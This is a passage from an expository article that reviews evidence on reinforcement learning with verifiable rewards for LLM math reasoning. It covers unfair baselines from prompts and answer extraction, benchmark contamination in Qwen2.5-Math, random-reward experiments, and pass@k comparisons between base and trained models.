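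The same problem affects tests outside mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared published RL models with their base models on multiple-choice questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while its RL-trained successor put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but a grading program that accepts only boxed answers would mark the first one wrong. On 500 science questions from the harder part of ARC, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's program, which accepts a stated answer in either form, measured a gain of 9.8 points. A third program, from Qwen's developers, also picks up letters elsewhere in the text and measured a gain of only 1.0 point.

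Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the reported gain disappeared when Lyu's program did the scoring. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. These percentages apply to prompts and scoring programs Lyu chose, not to the gains the models' developers published. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

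On MATH-500 and GSM8K, about 96% of the answers that Lyu's program could extract were in boxes, both before and after training, so programs that read only boxed answers missed few stated answers. Failure to extract answers is therefore probably not the main reason for low baselines in mathematics. A prompt can also lower the baseline by making the model solve fewer problems.

### Templates and filler text

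Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an extreme case. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports its MATH-500 score with several templates. Shao and colleagues tried more prompts in their paper's appendix.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template, which asks for reasoning inside tags | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default template | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues |
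| Qwen's default template | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| The label "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's instruction placed after the question | 63.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| Meaningless filler text before the question | 68.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| The question alone | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |

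Qwen's default template includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Moving that instruction after the question and replacing it with a generic opening message raised the score from 49.4% to 63.2%, the same score the model reached after 300 steps of training with the format reward.

Shao and colleagues found that the scorer could read an answer in 78.9% of responses with the default prompt and in 84.1% with the filler text. If the readable answers had been right equally often in both cases, the score would have risen only to about 52.7%. Most of the 19.4-point improvement must therefore come from readable answers being right more often. Adding filler is not enough in itself, since other randomly chosen text did not always help.

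Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the model on questions followed directly by their answers. A bare question would then resemble the training data more closely than one in a chat template. All the Qwen2.5 models they tested answered every question when given no template, whereas Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with one. The explanation is plausible for the bare question, but it doesn't obviously account for the filler text. Liu and colleagues also report that a badly matched template can destroy a model's reasoning, which RL then rebuilds. On a graph of that training run, the recovery would look like a model learning to reason.

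Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compared models with and without the official chat template. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both scored much lower on MATH-500 with it. When they repeated the experiments with random and other rewards, the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly returned it to the score it had without a template before training. This fits well with the original coin-toss run, which ended at 70.8%, within two points of the untrained model's score on bare questions. The run with correct rewards ended at 78.5%, so adapting to the template probably doesn't explain all of its gain.

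### An audit of seven papers

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers about RL for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Qwen's official figures or with scores from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which used one standard procedure. They did not rerun the experiments. (Prabhu is an author of both.) Most of the papers reported a baseline well below the other figure, and in several the trained model scored lower than the properly measured untrained one.

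The seven include *Spurious Rewards* and Wang and colleagues' paper on training with one example. The table shows the audit's method applied to both papers' MATH-500 results, using Hochlehnert and colleagues' baselines as the standard.

| Model and training | Reported baseline | Standard baseline | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
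| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, format reward | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one example (run by Shao and colleagues) | 41.6% | 64.6% | 54.8% | 13.2 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example (Wang and colleagues) | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The fourth row is the clearest case of a trained model falling below its base, but it is weak evidence against the method of Wang and colleagues. Shao and colleagues left out the entropy term in that run, and the checkpoint that Wang and colleagues had published for the same model scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues tested it. The 1.1-point difference in the third row is too small to matter. The format reward only brought the model to about the score it would have reached with a better prompt.

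*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the faults that the audit alleged in the other five papers. Three of the papers rewarded models for their own confidence or for low entropy. In one of these, the untrained model failed to follow the answer format for GSM8K, but it beat the trained model when the usual boxed format was used. Another compared its method with a zero-shot baseline (no worked examples in the prompt), although the official score with examples was at least as high as the trained model's. The audit also objected to the choice of temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, because at least one paper used a value that the model's documentation advises against.

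One weakness of the audit is that it compares a trained model's score from one procedure with an untrained model's score from another, and a better procedure might have raised both. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing zero-shot results with official scores that used worked examples is not entirely fair. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the comparison doesn't show how large the gain was.

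A fair comparison requires giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same test, which Hochlehnert and colleagues did using models with published weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three RL-trained versions of it scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. That is a gain of 12 to 15 points, about half of what Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

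Shao and colleagues released their full paper in June 2025, about two weeks after the audit. It still measures gains from 49.4%, but the appendix on prompts addresses part of the criticism. With the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, the untrained model scored 61.6%, so the prompt accounts for most of the gap between the two baselines. Training runs ended at similar scores whether they began with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" label or the instruction after the question. Shao and colleagues took this as evidence that their findings hold across prompts, but it also means that the gain is smaller when the starting prompt is better. By February 2026, they warned in their abstract of large gains from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to what the audit had argued.

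### Noise in small tests

AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Each question in the 40-question AMC set that Hochlehnert and colleagues used is worth 2.5. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on these tests could vary by more than ten points. A paper that reports one run before training and one after can therefore show a respectable gain by luck.

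The Open-RS developers, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and an Olympiad test after applying RL to a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with standard deviations between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Of the RL-trained versions of this model that they tested, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

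Besides the seed, hardware and generation settings also affect scores. The same model's AIME score differed by up to eight points between computer clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. A tight limit on response length lowered accuracy because it cut models off before they reached an answer.

Averaging ten runs cuts the noise from random seeds by a factor of about three, but it can't make up for having only 30 questions, which may happen to suit one model better than another.

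### Why the format still matters

A model that reliably finishes its response and puts the answer in the right place is better for many purposes. Software that uses the output needs to find the answer, and a response that loops until it runs out of space is useless. Developers have good reason to train for this, but this kind of gain is not evidence that the model can reason through problems it couldn't solve before.

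Training does not always make the model better at following instructions. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers, then asked it to put the answer after a four-hash marker instead. Before training, the model complied 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and when the model left out the marker, it nearly always used a box. In the fifth run, compliance rose slightly. The model had often learned to use one format habitually, even when asked for another.

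### What a fair baseline requires

Evaluators should test the untrained model as carefully as the trained one, giving both the same number of attempts and enough room to finish their responses. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the main reasons to doubt published gains. It also warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers, a change that ordinary accuracy doesn't penalise.

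Prompts and temperature need tuning separately for each model, since a setting that suits one may work badly for the other. The search should include the bare question and a few worked examples, and it should use different questions from the final test. The filler text stood out because of its score on MATH-500 itself, so 68.8% may be slightly too high. For small tests such as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, with the spread reported alongside the mean.

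Scoring is the easiest part to fix because it doesn't require another training run. Lyu recommends naming the program that extracts the answers, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, and rescoring the saved responses with a second program.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the evidence points to a fair baseline of roughly 64% to 69%, not 49.4%.

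## Test questions the model had already seen

Even a fair baseline is hard to interpret if the model has memorised the test questions. MATH has been public since 2021, and its questions circulate online together with worked solutions. A model trained on web text can memorise them, and developers find it hard to filter out every copy. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many of the answers in MATH-500, random rewards might have raised its score by making it retrieve them more often. That would still be elicitation, but of stored answers, which are useless on new questions.

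### Finishing questions from their opening words

Qwen's training data are not public, so Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving the model only the first part of test questions and letting it continue. One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, worked through the problem and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that. Nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴, so Qwen2.5-7B had almost certainly seen the question before.

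The table shows results for models that were given the first 60% of each question, without a chat template, and always generated the most likely next token. Minerva Math has 272 university-level questions. The LiveMathBench questions come from a May 2025 release, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Rest restored exactly, Llama3.1-8B | Rest restored exactly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen's accuracy, first 60% of question | Qwen's accuracy, full question |
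|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minerva Math | 0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests are a good comparison because they have the same format. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of 30 right whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%. On the 2025 questions, it got five right with the whole question and none with the first 60%. The spurious rewards in the original experiments also worked much better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, as we would expect if the model had seen the 2024 questions in training.

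The comparison with Llama is less informative for answers than for question text, because Llama3.1-8B rarely answered MATH-500 questions correctly even when it saw them in full. It got 1.6% of the full questions right and 2.4% of the shortened ones. Its fine-tuned version is a better control, scoring 43.6% on full questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each. It therefore kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters. A model can evidently answer some shortened questions without much memorization, because the first part can be enough to guess what the question asks.

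The test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. It doesn't show how much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards came from memory, because a model can reproduce a question's wording without having memorized the answer, and it can work out the answer to a question it has seen. A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into two groups of similar difficulty, questions the untrained model can restore and questions it can't, and compare the gains from random rewards between them.

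### An answer, a method or practice

"Having seen the question" can mean several things, each with different implications for how a model will do on new problems. The question about 2²⁴ can illustrate them. The number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24. Since 24 has eight divisors and the question excludes 1, the answer is 7.

If the question changes to 2³⁶, a model that has memorised only the answer will still output 7, while one that has memorised the method will count the nine divisors of 36, leave out 1 and output 8. The second model may still fail if the same mathematics appears in another form, such as the number of ways to arrange 36 chairs in equal rows of more than one chair. A model trained on many problems about divisors may solve the chair problem too, even if neither question was in its training data.

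Only the first case makes a test score meaningless as a measure of problem-solving. People learn mathematics by practising on similar problems, and developers hope a model will get this practice from pretraining. Mao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a model generalises when it applies a familiar procedure to a new problem. In all three cases, an improvement after random rewards could be elicitation, but in the last two it would carry over, to different extents, to questions outside the test.

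Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to have remembered methods as well as answers, since changing the numbers in a familiar problem did not lower its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning and valid Python in its answers to shortened questions, and they suspect that the training data contained the questions with detailed solutions. The model's code could therefore come from a general skill on some questions and from remembered solutions on others, so the evidence about code overlaps with the evidence about contamination.

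### Training on fresh arithmetic

To remove memory from the experiment, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins these with random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with between one and 20 steps of calculation. One five-step problem is

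45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step sets, using 700 problems from each for training and 300 for testing. An all-or-nothing reward would almost never have gone to any response, since a model rarely gets so many decimals right, so they gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, then (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

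reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

For the problem above, an answer of 8,586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8,600 is off by 14 and loses the whole first half, but it is still within 0.2% of the correct value, so it earns about 0.499. An answer of 20,000 earns nothing.

With correct rewards, the model's average score on the test problems rose steadily and eventually exceeded the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which counts only the best of 16 attempts at each problem. With coin-toss rewards, or rewards for matching the model's own common wrong answers, the score on the five-step problems stayed near its starting point or improved slightly and erratically, and these improvements faded on the ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers over right ones, the score quickly collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also did best with correct rewards,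 but it never exceeded its own best-of-16 score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains why random rewards worked on MATH-500. They argue that if ability were enough, random rewards should also have worked on fresh problems. That would follow if the two tests differed only in freshness, but they differ in several other ways.

The most important difference between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation is what a model has to do to improve. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain by changing its method, avoiding loops or finishing its answers. A RandomCalculation problem involves no choice of method and nothing to set up. The difficulty is carrying long decimals through many steps without error, and writing Python helps little if the model can't run it. If random rewards bring out good working habits, they should help with competition problems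 and do little for long arithmetic, whether or not the model has seen the questions.

The rewards also differed between the two benchmarks. On MATH-500, both the correct and the random reward were either 0 or 1. On RandomCalculation, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still a coin toss between 0 and 1, so the gap between their results partly reflects the extra information in partial credit. The published curves plot this same partial-credit score, so a model could rise from 0 to nearly 0.5 by learning to get the rough size of a number right, without giving one exact answer.

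The training questions also changed, from a broad collection of competition problems to a few hundred arithmetic expressions, and the choice of prompts can affect whether random rewards help. A better control would keep the original training set and rewards but test the model on new competition questions about as hard as those in MATH-500, or on old ones with new numbers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also compares the model's responses before and after training, using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on both arithmetic sets. Wu and colleagues take the high overlap as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised text. But with correct rewards, which they believe teach new reasoning, the overlap was also high on MATH-500, at 0.555, and low on the arithmetic sets, at 0.225 and 0.193. The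 overlap therefore depends far more on the kind of problem than on the reward. Two attempts at a long calculation share little text once one intermediate figure differs.

They also suggest that random rewards might favour memorised answers through GRPO's clipping rule, which may strengthen whatever is already likely. On MATH-500, the model was already very confident of the digits in its answers. However, a model is also confident of digits it can easily work out, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has improved under random rewards without clipping.

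### Looking for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of retrieval in the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They studied the model before and after training with spurious rewards, using checkpoints from Shao and colleagues.

Their first measurement was perplexity, which expresses how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of T tokens,

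perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of the log probabilities of the tokens )

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. During 150 steps of training with the incorrect reward, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell. The perplexity of the full text rose, so the model became worse at predicting the questions but more confident of their answers. Yan and colleagues call this the perplexity paradox and see it as a sign of a shortcut from a familiar question to a stored answer. In Llama and OLMo-2, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high.

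The rise for the full text needs no special explanation, because RL trains a model on its responses and not on the questions, and all three models got worse on this measure. The fall for the answers is consistent with retrieval, but also with any change that makes correct answers more likely, and accuracy rose most for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

The researchers then tried to locate the change. The model processes each token through 28 layers, each containing a feed-forward block, which earlier work has linked to stored facts. They copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. Signals from the feed-forward blocks carried over much more of the gain than signals from the attention heads, which move information between tokens. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer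 21. In an example whose answer was 4, a trace of the answer first appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 then strengthened it considerably. When the model got the same question wrong, the later layers still pushed towards 4, but the earlier trace was weaker.

Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20, the "Functional Anchor", trigger retrieval of a memorised answer, and that later layers, the "Structural Adapters", adjust the model's internal state to use that answer. To test this, they reset the feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model to their values before training.

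| Model | MATH-500 group | Minerva Math group |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 50% |
| After training | 98% | 88% |
| After training, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| After training, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on the MATH-500 group and 16 of the 38 gained on the Minerva Math group. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. These layers contribute to the gain but are not enough to produce it, since a model that kept only the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on the Minerva Math group, below the untrained model.

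It is less clear that these layers retrieve memorised answers. The groups in the table consist of questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and Yan and colleagues treat all such questions as leaked. By that definition, any improvement on MATH-500 counts as memory, even if it comes from better working habits. The untrained model also scored 78% on the MATH-500 group, which was supposed to contain only questions it got wrong. The sampling or the prompt presumably differed between the two measurements, so the model may have answered many of these questions correctly only some of the time.

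Minerva Math is also a difficulty for the study, which treats it as contaminated. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, the model reproduced the rest of only one of the 272. If it had not memorised the questions, the same layers contributed to an improvement that had little to do with memory.

The most practical experiment used a detector that reads layer 19 and flags questions that look leaked. When it flagged one, the researchers halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in that layer. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right, the detector flagged 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the detector flagged nothing and scores stayed the same. This shows that the detector is selective, but not that halving the neurons' activity would be harmless on those benchmarks,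 because the researchers never did so there. At face value, about 15% of the newly correct answers depended on these neurons. The share that depends on memory could be higher, since changing 50 neurons in one layer would not erase a memory spread over many layers.

### Gains that remembered answers cannot explain

Even Yan and colleagues found some improvement that they do not attribute to memory. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the gains were on the same questions in each case. The researchers suggest that the model learned to present its solutions better or made more use of abilities it already had.

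The large gains on newly generated problems are stronger evidence. OLMo-2 improved most on arithmetic questions with made-up names and amounts and on questions about where invented people live. No model can have memorised the answers to the second kind, because the people were made up for the questions.

Llama3.1-8B showed almost no memory of MATH-500 in the partial-question test, yet it too can gain from random rewards. When Mao and colleagues trained it on a maths instruction followed by random tokens, one of eight runs rose from about 25% to 64.0% on synthetic arithmetic. Three others fell to 5% or below, and the mean fell to 16.6%. A large gain is therefore possible without remembered answers, but the result doesn't show that one is likely.

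*Mirage or Method?* also argues that contamination is not necessary for gains from one-example training and other surprising forms of RL. It cites KOR-Bench questions on which both tested models improved, though neither showed any sign of having seen them.

These results rule out recall of particular answers, but not the benefit of training on similar problems. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that even problems generated from a template may appear in a huge training set. Word problems about prices and change are common on the web, so their models had certainly been trained on problems of this kind.

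Contamination may still have played a part in the original experiment. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized questions and solutions, many different disturbances could have brought out the same correct answer. That could help explain why it improved so much more regularly on MATH-500 than OLMo-2 did on synthetic problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The 21.4-point gain most likely came from a mixture of memorized solutions, better working habits and recovery from a poor prompt, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

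### Random rewards as a test for contamination

If random rewards bring out memorised answers, a developer can use them to look for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report on a later generation of its models, describes such a check. The developers prepared a set of questions for RL on the base model, including about 13,300 in mathematics, and removed questions that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests. They then trained the base model on this set with random rewards of 0 or 1. Test scores stayed flat or fell, which the developers took as evidence that the filtering had worked.

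The check depends on two assumptions. One is that an uncontaminated model will not gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues provide a counterexample from the same family of models. Half of their random-reward runs from a late OLMo-3 checkpoint improved from 30.0% to between 54.0% and 90.0% on newly generated arithmetic problems. A developer who saw a similar gain on a public test might wrongly conclude that the test had leaked.

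This doesn't contradict the flat scores in *Olmo 3*, which come from a different checkpoint, different training questions and harder tests, including AIME. It means a gain from random rewards is a reason to check for contamination, for example by shortening questions or changing their numbers, but doesn't establish it.

The other assumption is that random rewards will raise a contaminated model's score. This matters more for OLMo 3, because its developers rely on the absence of a gain. If random rewards helped in only half of all runs, as they did at that late checkpoint, one run would miss the effect half the time and five runs would all miss it about 3% of the time. Contamination might produce gains more consistently, as it may have done in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but nobody knows how consistently it would do so in OLMo 3. The developers could find out by training a copy of the model on some test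 questions and checking whether random rewards then raise its score on them. Without that comparison, the flat scores are weak evidence that the data were clean.

Random rewards also can't reveal test questions that leak into the training data after the base model is finished. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the RL data for OLMo 3 Instruct, a separate version of the model, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction. The model's score on that test rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL, and the paper attributes the rise to direct training on the puzzles.

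*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that further RL can weaken the signals that contamination detectors use to find leaked test questions. It is therefore safer to test a model for memorised questions before RL begins, and to search the RL data for them separately.

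## What the untrained model can do with more attempts

Part of the gain from correct rewards remains even when the base model has a good prompt and the test questions are new. That part could still be elicitation if the base model would have found the same solutions with more attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on many models and found that, with enough attempts, the base models overtook the trained ones.

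For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH questions, rewarding only correct answers. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per response. With one attempt per question, the trained models did better on all six benchmarks. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Even trained models that led by nearly 30 points with one attempt eventually fell behind.

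The curves also crossed in programming and in mathematics with images, where the starting models had already been fine-tuned. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, its accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Training makes a model's output less varied, which might explain the lost coverage, so they raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still fell behind the base model, so lower entropy explained only part of the loss.

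Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above the base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

### From crossing curves to a claim about learning

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more likely. Their argument has four premises:

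1. A model that reaches the right answer at least once in k attempts can solve the problem.
2. With enough attempts, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model.
3. The problems that the trained model solves are among those the base model solves.
4. The trained model's solutions are ones that the base model would also have written.

The crossing curves support only the second premise. To check the first, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution for five of six questions, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The base model was therefore not just guessing, though six questions is a very small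 sample for AIME, where guessing matters most.

Two models could solve the same number of problems but not the same ones, so testing the third premise requires comparing them question by question. On AIME 2024 and in programming, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

The evidence for the fourth premise is the weakest. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 responses to each from the trained model, and measured their perplexity under the base model. It was low, like that of the base model's more typical responses. But perplexity averages over every token, so a few unlikely but decisive ones can barely change it. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains ten choices that the base model would each make 10% of the time, and the rest is routine. Those choices raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the base model would make all ten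 about once in ten billion attempts. It might still solve the problem another way, but the low perplexity doesn't show that it would have written this solution.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only what the base model could have done with a particular number of attempts. Whether training that makes those solutions common counts as learning still depends on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow.

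### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can get questions right by guessing. On AIME, uniform guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts, or about 19 correct answers on a contest of 30 questions. Real models guess less often but more accurately. A model that can narrow the answer down to 50 candidates and guesses among them has a 73% chance of finding it within 64 attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from extra attempts. Guessing therefore favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

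In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written-out reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had a smaller DeepSeek model check each solution several times.

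When only the final answer counted, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on the 2025 contest, which the base model cannot have seen in training. The effect was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model could solve most of those problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva Math, which has many physics questions, reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

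The result depends on the checking model. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a base model with 50 lucky answers to a question has about a 40% chance of getting credit for at least one, which would make the trained model's lead look too small. If it wrongly rejects solutions that skip steps, the lead could look too large, since base models often write tersely. Wen and colleagues tried counting a solution as sound if any check, most checks or every check passed it, and they read some of the disputed cases themselves. The trained model still led on AIME. This result is better evidence than the six questions that Yue and colleagues read, but it comes from one pair of models.

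Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large GRPO group the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

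If 10% of responses contain sound reasoning, and 90% of those and 10% of the others reach the right answer, sound responses have an average advantage of about +1.9 and flawed ones about −0.2. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without checking it. The effect weakens as guessing succeeds more often and β approaches α, and it disappears when every answer in a group is right. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, but on a typical one of these questions, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

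The derivation holds whether the reasoning is new or the model already used it 10% of the time, so it doesn't show whether training elicits reasoning or teaches it.

Wen and colleagues returned to ordinary pass@k for programming, where tests make it nearly impossible to succeed by guessing. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-trained version of a distilled Qwen model, beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. But another group gave the same two models 2,048 attempts and found the starting model slightly ahead, with 62.8% against 62.5% on one version and 64.1% against 63.4% on another. The RL-trained model may have lost its lead between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

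### Problems gained and lost in longer training

Most of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested came from fairly short runs on mathematics alone. Researchers at NVIDIA argued that RL needs more time and more varied problems, and developed prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* summarises their findings: the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest.

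NVIDIA's follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes the method. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model distilled from R1, for about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. A weak penalty kept the model close to a reference copy. Whenever progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, so the penalty no longer held it near its starting point. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are for a single attempt, so they don't show whether coverage grew.

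*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage directly. The researchers gave each trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
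|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is luck, because a question that a model solves about once in 8,192 attempts will be solved in some samples and not in others. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

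The second version of ProRL lost 175 of the 2,563 questions that the starting model could solve (6.8%) and gained 48 of the 841 that the starting model couldn't (5.7%). It lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained, partly because the starting model could solve about three times as many questions as it couldn't. Coverage shrank overall, but training also made a small share of apparently unsolvable questions solvable.

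Guessing accounts for some of the losses. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the first version of ProRL lost 26 questions and gained three. A model that varies its answers may guess the right name or date on such a test. But ProRL also lost 37 programming questions and gained 16, and guessing is unlikely to explain those losses.

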